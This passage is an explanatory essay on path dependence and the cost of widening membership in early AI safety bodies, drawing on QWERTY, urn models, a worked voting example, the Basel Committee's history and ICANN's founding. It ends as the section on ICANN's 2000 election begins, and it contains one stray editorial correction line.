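# Path Dependence in Early AI Safety Institutions and the Cost of Changing Their Membership Later

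## How an institution's first choices can bind its later ones

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study the risks they pose. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of their institutes in San Francisco, according to the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Twenty months later, the network had a new name but the same ten members, according to the list in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by AISI, the British institute.

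AI safety institutions are often founded quickly by a small group. A few companies or governments agree that something is needed, write some rules, start work, and leave for later the question of who else should belong. The founding membership is the people, companies or states with a vote or a seat when a body writes its first rules. A later correction is any change to membership, voting or participation rules that members make after work has begun, in response to complaints about who has a say. Starting small is harmless if later corrections are easy, but if they are hard, the founders have decided a good deal for people who had no part in the founding.

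Path dependence means that earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder, so the order of events affects the result. A membership list that has not changed for twenty months does not prove path dependence. Other countries may not have asked to join, the ten members may have turned some away or may think ten is the right number, or twenty months may be too short a time to expect a change.

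### The typewriter and the urn

The best-known example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the QWERTY layout to around 1870, when the inventor Christopher Sholes kept rearranging the keys of an early machine to stop its typebars from jamming. David estimated that the United States had at most a little over 5,000 QWERTY machines in 1880. Better mechanisms soon removed the jamming problem, and rival keyboards went on sale, including one whose ten home-row letters could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the middle of the 1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

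David's explanation centers on touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and used the QWERTY layout from the start. Typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had, and offices wanted the machines most typists knew. Manufacturers could fit a different keyboard cheaply, but retraining a typist was expensive, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. Something similar can happen in institutions. When founders have already arranged laws, staff and habits around a rule, and newcomers have little in place, the newcomers will usually adapt.

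An urn illustrates the arithmetic behind the story. It starts with one red ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned together with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after two reds it is 3/4. The first draw moves the share of red balls by almost 17 percentage points, while the hundredth moves it by less than one. The share therefore settles down, but nobody can predict where. In the more extreme version that David applied to keyboards, every choice keeps adding to the attraction of the next, so one colour's share approaches 100 percent, and early luck plays a large part in deciding which colour. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, worked through the same logic for technologies that improve as more people adopt them. An economy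 can end up, by accident, with a technology that may not be the best one and that ordinary taxes and subsidies will not easily dislodge.

The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the argument to politics in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He complains that scholars use "path dependence" in two senses. The loose sense is that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of nearly everything and so doesn't help in judging institutions. Pierson keeps to the strict sense, in which each step along a path makes the path harder to leave.

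### What holds a first choice in place

Past spending can bind an institution's later choices because it still yields benefits. A body that already has a secretariat, a calendar of meetings and a set of working tests gets more out of its next million than a rival that must first pay for all three, so staying with the existing body may be perfectly rational. People tend to name this mechanism first and call it sunk costs. Pierson dislikes the label, with reason, because to an economist a sunk cost is gone and should not affect the next decision.

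Learning also ties an institution to its early choices, because staff get better at the work they already do. In a safety body, they develop a threat model, which is an account of what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and which harms the body therefore tests for or guards against. Suppose an institute starts from the fear that a model might help somebody make a biological weapon. It hires biologists, who write tests that produce findings about biology. The institute may then overlook fraud without ever deciding that fraud matters less, because no one on the staff has the job of looking for it. Pierson describes a similar effect in how people think, in which people in complicated settings absorb information that fits their existing "mental maps" and filter out the rest. Pierson's evidence comes from cognitive psychology and the study of organisations, so applying it to AI bodies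 is a plausible guess that needs checking case by case.

The need to coordinate can keep a rule in place even if nobody thinks the rule is good. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, describes friends who want to meet downtown but cannot confer beforehand. Any spot will do if everyone picks the same one, and the spot where they met last time stands out only because they met there. The article quotes the philosopher David Lewis's phrase for this, "we're here because we're here". Similarly, a sixth government has reason to adopt a testing standard that five others already use, even if it would have written the standard differently.

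Coordination is also the mechanism that a strong authority can most easily undo. Pierson points out that the British government could move the country to metric units because switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at once. Railways are a rougher example. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls that the United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and that the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Jedlička expects early technical and governance choices in AI to leave similar marks, and calls them "foundational imprints". Most international bodies have no government above them that could order such a switch.

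People who gain from a rule will also defend it. The US Federal Reserve has twelve regional banks where other countries have one central bank. David traces this structure to the 1913 law that created it, and to the influence over that law of national banks and clearing houses in what were then the main financial centres. Eighty years later, the structure still reflected their interests. Pierson adds that those with authority to make rules can make rules that give them more authority, so a small early advantage can grow. As it grows, it becomes harder to see because the weaker side stops objecting, so a lack of objections is poor evidence of consent.

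In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) applies this kind of reasoning to AI governance. Stix warns that a coordinating body's procedures may let the body itself decide on new members, and that the body will amplify the interests its current members share. Most of the institutions Stix was designing did not exist yet, so the warning rests on theory and on older organisations.

The remaining mechanism is the rule for changing the rules, which founders often make demanding on purpose. They may fear that opponents will one day run the institution, a motive Pierson takes from the political scientist Terry Moe. They may also want to make their own promises believable by giving up the power to break them. Examples include unanimity rules in the European Union and the several supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution. Some cooperation would never begin without such protection, but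 it also makes the founders' mistakes harder to correct.

### A vote, worked through

This invented example covers only the counting of votes. Ten members found a body and decide everything, including admissions, by a two-thirds majority. Seven prefer priority A and three prefer priority B. A motion needs seven votes, so A passes. Eleven outsiders want to join, and all of them prefer B. If they had been founders too, B would have had 14 of 21 votes, exactly two-thirds, and would have passed at the start.

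The two versions have the same preferences and voting rule and differ only in the order of arrival. The eleven cannot change the outcome by joining later, because joining takes seven votes from the original ten and only three of those members have any reason to want them. At least four of the other seven would have to vote for newcomers who would then outvote them. Any four of those seven are therefore a blocking minority, a group too small to pass a decision but large enough to stop one.

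What if the seven relent a little, and let in some of the eleven?

| Newcomers admitted | Members | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes needed | What can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 7 | A |
| 1 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 8 | neither |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 | neither |
| 10 | 20 | 7 | 13 | 14 | neither |
| 11 | 21 | 7 | 14 | 14 | B |

The seven lose the power to pass anything by themselves once a single newcomer joins, which gives them a reason to refuse even one. But they keep their veto until the eleventh arrives. In between, neither camp can pass a motion, so whatever the seven adopted at the start stays in force. Under a simple majority, B would need only five newcomers to take control, with 8 votes of 15.

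The eleven would struggle to buy their way in, even if B is worth more to fourteen members than A is to seven. In theory, some payment or concession should then leave everybody better off. This reasoning comes from Ronald Coase, whose work David discusses in the 1994 article as the root of the view that institutional details hardly matter when bargaining costs nothing. Among governments or companies, bargaining costs a lot. The four who switched sides would want an assurance that the newcomers will not later use their votes against them, and little could enforce it once B has its 14. The eleven could also set up a body of their own and perhaps take the three with them. Any body, existing or possible, to which a dissatisfied party can turn is an outside option, and a believable threat to use it may win admission when argument has failed.

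### A choice may last because it was a good one

Lock-in is the strong form of path dependence, in which the switching costs are too high for those who could leave the chosen path. Persistence means only that the original choice is still in place. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long stressed this difference, starting with the keyboard. David had cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which retraining a typist on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing records and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is the worse layout. If they are right, the most famous example of lock-in to a bad standard shows only that people kept using a decent one.

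A few years later, Liebowitz and Margolis made their general argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, which distinguishes three kinds of path dependence. In the first, a choice lasts and does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life because they happened to start there. In the second, the choice lasts and turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time, so it was not a failure of judgement. In the third, the choice lasts although a better course was both known and feasible. Only the third kind involves an error that somebody could have remedied, and Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare and hard to establish. They complain that writers on path dependence collect examples of harmless persistence and then treat them as avoidable errors.

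Pierson replies that the remedies Liebowitz and Margolis have in mind work in markets. An investor can profit by backing a product that will win in the long run, but nobody can patent a fairer voting rule and profit from it. Political bodies also seldom face competitors ready to replace them. And a politician who reforms one bears the burden now, while a successor gets the benefit.

[Correction: delete the stray words "I find..." at the end of the paragraph above. The section continues here.]

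That explains well why political errors would last. It does not show that any particular arrangement is an error, which critics still have to demonstrate. An objection recorded at the founding is valuable for this purpose because it proves that somebody knew of an alternative. Liebowitz and Margolis add up everybody's gains and losses, whereas lock-in depends on the gains and losses of those with the power to change course. In the invented vote, the seven who decide would lose by opening membership, however much the other fourteen would gain.

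### Change that leaves the old rules standing

The political scientists Kathleen Thelen and James Mahoney object to the theory for a different reason. They argue that it misses most of what happens in institutions by focusing on long stability and rare upheaval, because people who cannot repeal a rule find ways around it. They add new rules beside the old ones, which Thelen and Mahoney call layering, or use an old rule for a purpose its makers never intended, which they call conversion. Layering suits reformers who face a strong veto, since defenders of the old rules don't have to give anything up, while conversion suits reformers who face a loosely worded rule.

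In the invented body, the three might persuade the seven to tolerate a working group on B, with the eleven as non-voting observers. Five years later, that group could be producing most of what the body publishes, and anyone who looked only at the membership list would wrongly report lock-in. It is just as easy to mistake a longer membership list for change, because a body can double its membership and go on publishing exactly what it published before. Layering also happens across a whole field, when people who have given up on an old body set up a new one next to it. Stix thinks this might be quicker and cheaper than rebuilding the old one.

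### Or were the founders simply strong?

The founders of an institution are usually rich states and large companies, because they have the means to found one. They might well get their way even in a body they joined last. If so, their power explains both why they were founders and why they get their way, and joining first has no effect. The hypothetical vote avoids this problem by giving every member equal weight, which real bodies do not do even when their statutes provide for it.

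Evidence can separate the effect of power from the effect of order of arrival only in cases where the two would lead to different outcomes. If a founder grows weaker over the decades but keeps its privileges, that favours path dependence, because power alone would predict that they shrink. If a strong latecomer joins and the priorities soon move its way, that favours power. Bodies that were open to everyone from the first day are a useful check, because if rich members dominate the output there as well, a narrow founding cannot be the cause. The best evidence would come from a pair of bodies with mostly the same powerful members but different founding rules, though such pairs are scarce and never do quite the same job.

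Both explanations will often hold at once. Power explains the shape of the Federal Reserve in 1913, but something else must explain why it kept that shape. Pierson also points out that authority tends to produce more authority, so a member that is powerful now may be so partly because it was a founder. A fair comparison therefore uses the member's strength before the body existed.

### What a correction costs

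Founders have little reason to go to the trouble of making a correction unless others might stop accepting what the body does. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, where those affected accept a body because they have a say in it, from output legitimacy, where they accept it because its results work. A small founding group usually has to rely on output legitimacy. This is difficult for a safety body because its successes are accidents that do not happen, which are hard to demonstrate.

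The burden of correcting an institution's membership consists of years of delay, money, staff time and earlier rules that stay in force, which have no common unit. The delay runs from the first recorded complaint to the day the new rule takes effect. The money and staff time include what is spent on negotiation and on any new secretariat or travel fund. The earlier rules are easy to overlook. A new member can vote on the next rule, but the old ones still bind people who had no part in making them, as in the middle rows of the table. A correction can require little money and still leave years of such rules in force.

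Authority lost to rival bodies is the hardest part to measure. According to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), in July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Ethiopia, which has no seat in the network of safety institutes, was among the countries that signed. It is unknown whether Ethiopia ever wanted a seat, so the signing shows that countries have an alternative to the network, but not how much authority, if any, the network has lost to it.

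## The Basel Committee: bank rules written by a dozen rich countries until 2009

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. It started with twelve member countries, about as many as the network of AI safety institutes has now, and its half century of work provides good evidence of how a small founding membership affects the rules.

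The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, according to the committee's own history (Basel Committee, 2001). It had been a bad year in currency and banking markets, and Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany and Franklin National Bank in the United States had failed. The BIS, the Basel-based bank for central banks that houses the committee, says the two failures exposed how little supervision banks' international business was getting.

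Drach (2018), in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, used central bank archives to find out who sat on the committee. From the first meeting in early 1975 to the end of 1987, the twelve countries sent 120 delegates. Half worked in banking supervision and half in the foreign exchange departments of central banks. One of the 120 was a woman. The delegates were senior officials rather than governors, but the governors could not write the reports without them. The Bank of England supplied the chairman until 1988.

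The committee's first job was to make sure that no bank's foreign branch escaped supervision. Its concerns widened in the early 1980s, when Latin American governments could not repay the big international banks, whose capital was already shrinking. Capital is roughly the shareholders' own money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The members worried that a default by a borrower in a poor country could bring down a bank in a rich one. They did not see the harm that a surge in foreign lending might do to the borrower's country as part of the problem.

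Their answer was the Basel Committee's accord of July 1988, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*. It asked international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their loans and other assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. The common minimum was also meant to narrow the advantage of banks in countries with lax rules, which could undercut banks elsewhere.

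### From twelve countries to more than a hundred

The accord had no legal force, and the committee meant it only for its own members' international banks. Yet by 1999 more than 100 countries had built it into their banking rules, often for purely domestic banks as well. Cornford (2000), in *The Basle Committee's Proposals for Revised Capital Standards*, gives several reasons. Seven of the committee's twelve countries belonged to the European Economic Community, which wrote very similar rules into its own law. The committee also promoted its work to supervisors everywhere. And banks that wanted to open in New York or London increasingly had to show that their home supervisors met the Basel standard. A 1991 American law, for example, made the quality of home supervision a condition of entry, and regulators could consider the home country's capital rules when judging it.

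A non-member could therefore ignore the accord only if its banks did not want to operate abroad. It could also make small changes to the rules for its own banks. Australia, which had no seat until 2009, let its banks treat certain Asian banks, such as the Hongkong and Shanghai Banking Corporation and the Development Bank of Singapore, as safer than the accord did. But this affected the capital calculations only for Australian banks' lending. Banks in New York, London and Tokyo did far more of the world's lending, and their supervisors followed the committee.

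Twelve countries could write rules for their own banks without anyone else's consent, but as the rules spread, they were also setting terms for people who had no say. Cornford reports growing questions about how representative the committee was. *The Basel Committee and Global Governance*, a paper for the Group of Twenty-Four developing countries, argued that the committee may once have suited the Group of Ten but that its decision-making no longer fitted its global reach.

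### The OECD test

The accord made membership matter through its risk weights. A bank must hold capital equal to 8 percent of a loan with a 100 percent weight, and a fifth of that for a loan with a 20 percent weight. The drafters gave the lowest weights to borrowers in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states, and in countries with special lending arrangements with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which at the time added only Saudi Arabia. Using the weights Cornford lists, the capital required for a $100 million loan is as follows.

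| Borrower | Weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| OECD government | 0% | nothing |
| Bank in an OECD country, any length of loan | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Bank outside the OECD, loan of up to one year | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Bank outside the OECD, loan of over one year | 100% | $8 million |
| Government outside the OECD | 100% | $8 million |

Lenders had to hold only a fifth as much capital against a six-month loan to a Thai bank as against a loan to the Thai government, even though a government's financial trouble usually hurts its country's banks.

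Capital is expensive, so these differences affect prices. Suppose a lender earns a margin of 1 percent on the loan, or $1 million a year. That is a return of 12.5 percent on $8 million of capital and 62.5 percent on $1.6 million. A lender satisfied with 12.5 percent could make the loan with the 20 percent weight for a margin of 0.2 percent. Real gaps were smaller, because many banks held more capital than the minimum and made their own estimates of risk. Weder and Wedow (2002), in *Will Basel II Affect International Capital Flows to Emerging Markets?*, report that experts close to the committee made this point.

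South Korea shows how much capital requirements depended on OECD membership. When it joined in December 1996, the capital a bank had to hold against a two-year loan of $100 million to a Korean bank fell from $8 million to $1.6 million. For a dollar loan of the same size to the Korean government, the requirement fell from $8 million to zero. Joining did not change the borrowers' finances. The OECD reviewed a country's policies before admitting it, so membership gave lenders some information about the country, but not enough. A year after joining, South Korea needed an emergency loan from the IMF.

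### Why the committee drew the line there

*In the club* (Bruneau 2023) draws on the committee's files and finds that its rich members did favour themselves, but that the idea of a privileged group grew out of a quarrel among them. European Community policies threatened the members outside the Community, Canada, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. These five countries did not want a rule that would penalise their own banks and public bodies. They also wanted to keep the option of borrowing cheaply in foreign currencies, though most of them were not doing so at the time. The privileged group therefore had to include every member of the committee.

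For a while the members wavered between the OECD and a group made up of the European Community and the Group of Ten. The OECD first appears in the files in 1987, only a year before the accord. Bruneau argues that they chose it because its countries had the qualities that central bankers associated with good borrowers. So the choice was partly a sincere judgement about risk. But the members were deciding how to treat each other fairly, and the countries they left out had no delegate to ask for fair treatment too.

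The outsiders did get one concession, though they had no part in making it. Loans of up to one year to banks outside the OECD received a lower weight, in part to "help reduce political objections", according to a document that Bruneau quotes. This made short loans to those banks much cheaper than long ones, and it became the feature that critics attacked most.

By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, the OECD test was an error only if a better rule was both known and feasible. The members knew of alternatives. A 1985 document describes a riskier class for countries that had rescheduled their debts, which would have included at least fifteen, from Argentina to the Philippines. One of them was Turkey, an OECD member, whose government the 1988 accord still treated as riskless. By 1991, the files held complaints from Algeria, Hong Kong, Singapore and the Group of Twenty-Four. In 1994, when the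 OECD began to admit emerging economies, the committee added a condition that a country must not have rescheduled its foreign government debt within the previous five years. It reviewed alternatives again in 1997 and kept the OECD test.

Feasibility is harder to judge. A simple public list had advantages in 1988, when every supervisor had to be able to apply the rule. The 1994 condition suggests that the members saw the test's weakness and preferred to repair the test rather than replace it, as one would expect once dozens of countries had written the list into their own regulations.

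### Short loans and the Asian crisis

A bank that borrows for six months and lends for ten years depends on its creditors to renew their loans. In 1997 foreign creditors stopped renewing loans in several Asian countries, and a financial crisis followed. Hellou and Boutillier (2017), in *The impact of regulatory requirements on the banking flows to emerging countries*, cite an estimate that 64 percent of bank flows to the five crisis countries that year were short-term, and they blame the Basel accord's risk weights. Cornford also says that the accord encouraged short-term lending between banks, and the same claim appears in the preface to Weder and Wedow's OECD Development Centre study.

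The accord gave lenders a real incentive to make short loans, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Lenders tend to keep loans short when they are nervous about a borrower, so a high share of short loans does not show how many of them the accord caused. The accord also no longer favoured short loans to South Korean banks from December 1996, because a lender then needed $1.6 million of capital for a $100 million loan of any length.

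Hellou and Boutillier's own statistical work is better evidence that the categories affected lending in general. They studied lending from 19 developed countries to 37 emerging ones and found that OECD membership had a significant effect between 1990 and 2006, and that credit ratings did from 2007 to 2014. This shift matches the change in the rules, though lenders would have paid attention to ratings anyway.

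### Credit ratings replace the list

The committee proposed a new accord, Basel II, in June 1999 and published the final version in June 2004. Basel II dropped the OECD test and based a loan's weight on the borrower's credit rating or, for banks with advanced systems, on the bank's own model of the risk. Under the committee's January 2001 proposal, the weight was zero for a government rated AA- or better, 50 percent for one rated around BBB and 150 percent for one rated below B-. The capital required for the $100 million loan would have been zero, $4 million and $12 million, respectively.

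Many outsiders gained nothing from this. Governments rated between BB+ and B-, and those with no rating, kept a risk weight of 100 percent. Weder and Wedow calculated that interest margins for lower-rated countries could triple if banks used their own models and always held the minimum capital. They expected a much milder effect, because banks were unlikely to hold only the minimum and the committee had softened its plan in November 2001.

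The committee still had only thirteen member countries when it abandoned the OECD test: the original twelve and Spain, which had joined in 2001. Outsiders had complained, and an Asian crisis had embarrassed the committee, but no outsider voted. A narrow body can correct its own rules, at least when its members dislike them too. Bankers and supervisors in rich countries had their own reasons to want Basel I gone, since it required as much capital for a loan to a first-rate company as for a customer's overdraft.

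Lall's *Reforming Global Banking Standards* traces how Basel II came to let banks use their own models. The Institute of International Finance, a lobby for large banks, had pressed for this since 1997. Peter Cooke, who chaired the committee until 1988, had helped found the institute, which also had close ties to later chairmen. Supervisors were sceptical at first, and the 1999 proposal gave the idea a few paragraphs, but the 2001 draft set it out in full. The central banks of India and China and a South African banking association objected only after that draft, arguing that big banks in rich countries would gain and their own banks would not. Five emerging economies protested again at a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002, and the chairman accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". The credit rules hardly changed between 2001 and 2004.

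Lall calls this first-mover advantage, and Pierson made the same argument about politics in general. Each year of work on the models made them harder to drop, so an objection that might have succeeded in 1999 had no chance by 2002. In the committee's own trial of the new rules, minimum capital fell by up to 26.7 percent for banks using the most advanced models and rose by 1.7 percent for those using the standard method.

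However, some of Lall's evidence suggests that privileged access to the drafters mattered more than national membership. Small American and Japanese banks also objected in 2001 without success, though their governments had been on the committee from the start. A match between what the lobby asked for and what the committee adopted does not prove that lobbying was the cause, since the supervisors also wanted rules that tracked risk more closely.

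### Seven months in 2008 and 2009

Emerging economies had been asking for more say for years. In November 2000, experts from eleven of them formed a group to propose an alternative to the rich countries' reform agenda. Its 2001 report criticised the lack of emerging-country representation in global bodies but had little effect. Central banks in Asia and the Pacific also suggested creating an Asian rival to the committee. According to Walter's *Emerging Countries in Global Financial Standard Setting* (2019), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority backed the idea, but Andrew Crockett, who ran the BIS, prevented it through personal diplomacy and by opening BIS offices in Hong Kong and Mexico, without any emerging economy gaining a seat on the committee.

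The committee had offered non-members other ways to participate. Supervisors from outside the Group of Ten helped draft its 1997 principles for good supervision, and a liaison group later brought members and non-members together. This was layering, because the thirteen member countries still wrote the capital rules.

Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The crisis had started in the founders' banking systems, under rules the founders had written. In November, the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), which includes the largest emerging economies, met in Washington and called on the main standard-setting bodies to review their membership. On 13 March 2009, the Basel Committee (2009) announced that it was inviting Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia. On 10 June, the Basel Committee (2009) invited the remaining G20 countries (Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South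 Africa and Turkey), along with Hong Kong and Singapore. The two rounds raised membership from 13 to 27 in three months. The committee's governing body expanded in the same way.

All those invited accepted at once. Walter points out that they had been applying Basel standards for years, so joining required little of them. The founders could no longer claim that good results made up for a narrow membership. Most of the organised pressure of the previous decade had come from countries the founders could ignore, but the G20 call came from a meeting that included the founders' own presidents and prime ministers.

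The committee had once used the OECD's membership list to decide which governments were riskless, and it largely used the G20's list to choose its own new members. This was quick because nobody had to argue over each candidate, but it set a new boundary that has barely moved since. The committee reached 28 members, counting the European Union. *International organizations*, a page that Poland's financial supervisor, the KNF, updated in April 2026, still gives that number. The members include Luxembourg but not Poland.

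### Whether the new seats brought influence

Walter counted nine emerging economies among the committee's 28 members in 2019. Under the two-thirds rule in the previous section's hypothetical vote, they would be one member short of a blocking minority. But the committee works by consensus, so in principle a few determined members can hold up a decision.

Several studies find that the founders stayed in charge. Walter cites Chey (2016), Jones and Knaack (2019) and an earlier Walter study (2016) as evidence that the major Western countries still dominate regulatory agreements, and that the development needs of poorer countries come second to the stability of rich ones. Duvvuri Subbarao, who ran India's central bank from 2008 to 2013, said that the advanced economies would settle a deal before the formal meeting, so that emerging markets had "a vote but not a voice". A later deputy governor in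 India disagreed and said that the situation was slowly improving. People from long-standing member countries have also kept the top posts. In 2019, a Spaniard succeeded a Swede as chairman, and a Canadian succeeded an American as secretary general.

The new members' best-documented successes were in blocking or changing proposals. After the crisis, the committee considered ending the zero risk weight for a government's debt in its own currency. Emerging members opposed this, as did some rich ones. In December 2017, the committee acknowledged that it had no consensus and kept the zero weight, which dated from 1988. With support from European members and development banks, the new members also won changes between 2009 and 2011 to proposals that would have made trade finance more expensive. They had allies among the founders in both cases, so it is unclear what they could have achieved alone.

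China may be an exception. Other participants told Walter that its influence had grown since 2009, though not yet to the level of the United States or the main European members. That fits the explanation based on power, since China's economy was growing far faster than any founder's. Randal Quarles, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, says in Central Banking's *US has got what it wanted from Basel, say former regulators*, "Since its inception, Basel has been essentially driven by the US interest". The United States also helped write Basel II and then failed to adopt it before 2009, which few other members could have done as comfortably.

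Power cannot explain why Luxembourg, Belgium and Sweden have seats when Poland does not. Eight of the 28 members are European Union countries, and the EU also has its own seat. A committee formed today would hardly distribute its seats this way. Luxembourg, Belgium and Sweden were founders and kept their seats as the world economy shifted away from Europe, as path dependence predicts. This is strong evidence of path dependence in the committee's membership, but weaker evidence of it in the content of the rules.

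The rules did change after 2009, but the enlargement probably had little to do with it. Basel III, which the committee agreed in 2010 and completed in 2017, requires banks to hold more and better capital and adds limits on their total borrowing. The crisis had discredited the old rules, and the G20 leaders set the agenda and the deadline. The sharpest disputes in the negotiations were between Americans and Europeans. The final reforms did limit how far banks can use their own models to reduce their required capital, a practice emerging economies had objected to in 2001, but the committee's stated reason was that investors had lost faith in the banks' figures.

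### Why nobody left

The newcomers stayed, which is strange if they got so little influence. Walter found that none had left or threatened to, and that the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) had set up alternatives to Western-led lending institutions but had not tried to do so for bank rules. Officials seemed puzzled when Walter asked about a "BRICS Basel".

Walter argues that members join to learn. Delegates from Indonesia or China sit in working groups with the world's most experienced supervisors and take home what they hear. They also get a close look at problems in American and European banks, which can spread to their own economies. Walter notes that this implies rich-country dominance reduces newcomers' influence but increases what they can learn. They might learn less from a committee that gave every country an equal voice.

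Members also have to do fairly little in return. Basel standards are not treaties, and the 2017 text of Basel III mentions national discretion 22 times. In 2019, the nine emerging members lagged behind the rich ones in adopting the standards, but the average emerging member had left about as many untouched as the United States had, and fewer than Australia.

Much of Walter's evidence comes from off-the-record talks with senior officials, who gain most from the learning, travel and status. A finance minister or a small business in the same country might judge the bargain differently. The fact that no country left is stronger evidence because it does not depend on interviews. It shows that countries preferred staying to leaving, but not that they valued membership highly, since leaving would not free their banks from the standards that foreign supervisors expect.

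The newcomers also came to defend the new membership. When Walter asked whether neighbouring countries should join too, their officials usually supported keeping the G20-based membership and consulting everyone else through regional groups. The comparable bodies for insurance and securities each have well over a hundred member countries, so a larger committee is clearly possible. But each addition would dilute the status and access that the 2009 newcomers had just gained, which gave them much the same reason to refuse others as the majority had in the invented vote.

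### What the correction cost

The accord that dropped the OECD test came 13 years after the complaints in the 1991 file. Hong Kong and Singapore, which were among the complainants, waited 18 years for seats. Once the G20 leaders acted, the two enlargements took seven months.

Enlargement itself probably cost the committee little. Its secretariat had only twelve people in 2001, most on loan from member institutions, and the BIS provided the premises. The new members had the heavier burden because they needed specialists and data to make use of their seats. Regulators in one emerging economy told Walter that they could not participate fully in some technical discussions because they lacked detailed figures on their own banks. The larger membership did not slow the work either. The committee published more standards a year after 2009 than before the crisis, although the crisis had created much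 of that work.

The main disadvantage of joining late was having to accept earlier rules. The countries that joined in 2009 took on a rulebook more than twenty years old, and members agree to apply the committee's standards in full to their international banks. Basel III kept the basic structure of Basel II, including the use of banks' own models to measure risk. The committee limited those models 16 years after India, China and South Africa had objected, and it allowed more years to phase in the limit.

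The committee lost little authority to rivals, since the Asian alternative was discussed but never created. It temporarily lost control of its agenda to the G20 in 2008 and 2009. It also lost authority less visibly, in how countries apply its rules. Walter cites Jones and Zeitz (2017), who describe adoption in developing countries as often "shallow and highly selective". A supervisor who finds a Basel rule unsuitable can apply a light version, which is much easier than founding another committee.

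## ICANN: eighteen years of changing who oversees internet names

A country that dislikes a decision about internet names cannot apply a weaker version of it, as it can with a Basel rule, because names work only if every computer looks them up in the same place. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company based in Los Angeles, has run that system since 1998. Its founding plan gave internet users almost half the seats on its board, but they now have one of sixteen. The US government set up the arrangement and planned to withdraw by 2000, but did not do so until 2016.

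### What ICANN controls

When somebody types a web address, the computer finds the right machine by reading the name from its ending. A short file called the root zone lists every valid ending, such as .com, .org or .fr, and the machines that hold the records for it. For almost all users, an address works only if its ending is in this file. ICANN decides which endings go in. Its contracts with the companies that run .com and other generic endings, and with the firms that sell names to the public, extend its rules to everyone who registers a name. ICANN also distributes blocks of numerical addresses to regional registries and keeps the tables of codes that internet software relies on. It has no power over what websites publish.

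Before 1998, the computer scientist Jon Postel did the central work of overseeing internet names under contracts with the US government. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that disliked the move to ICANN, said Postel had a staff of two and a budget of $250,000, compared with $5.9 million for the early ICANN. A private firm, Network Solutions, had a monopoly on registering names in .com. As business moved online, trademark owners, rival firms and foreign governments objected to this arrangement.

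The Carter Center, the American charity that monitored ICANN's first election, writes in its *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* that the United States wanted to bring competition to the sale of names and to reduce a single government's control over a worldwide network. The usual solution would have been a treaty body with governments as members, but the Commerce Department chose a private company in a policy statement of June 1998, which set 30 September 2000 as the latest date for handing over control.

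*The End of the Experiment* (Palfrey, 2004) lists ICANN's founders as a few individuals, a few private standards bodies, several corporations and the Commerce Department. Postel and a lawyer, Joe Sims, picked the first nine directors after private consultations, looking for people who had not taken sides in the earlier quarrels over names. A president held the tenth seat. Postel died in October 1998, before ICANN had properly started, and it lost the person whom most engineers trusted.

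The full board was to have nineteen seats. Three "supporting organisations", which represented technical bodies and the domain name business, would fill nine. Individual users around the world would fill another nine, and the president would have the last. The founders left the appointed directors to decide how the users would choose.

### Two early legal critiques

Weinberg (2000), in *ICANN and the Problem of Legitimacy*, argued that ICANN was making public policy without the checks that normally apply to public bodies. In Palfrey's summary, Weinberg saw ICANN as working like a government agency but with no court to correct its mistakes. ICANN defended itself by saying that it acted only on the consensus of the internet community. Weinberg called this "illusory", because ICANN had no procedure for finding out whether a consensus existed and often acted without any clear sign of one.

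Froomkin (2000), in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace*, attacked the Commerce Department's part in the arrangement. American agencies that make rules must publish them in draft, take comments and face review in court. If ICANN was making rules on the department's behalf, Froomkin argued, the department was evading those duties. If ICANN was making them independently, the government had handed public power to a private corporation, and the Constitution restricts such transfers. Sims, by then ICANN's lawyer, and Cynthia Bauerly rejected both charges in a published reply. The dispute mattered much less after the department's contract ended in 2016.

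Froomkin's main example was a set of arbitration rules that ICANN imposed on everyone who registers a name. The rules let a trademark owner ask a private panel to take a name away from the person who registered it, and Froomkin said they favoured trademark owners. The appointed board adopted them in 1999, before any user had voted for a director, and their main terms still apply. They are the clearest case at ICANN of a founding rule that has lasted through every later change in the board's membership.

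More seats for users would have answered only part of this criticism. Weinberg complained about procedure. Froomkin wanted ICANN to do less, and in a later reply to Sims and Bauerly he proposed limiting it to technical coordination. The first correction still focused on seats.

### The worldwide election of 2000

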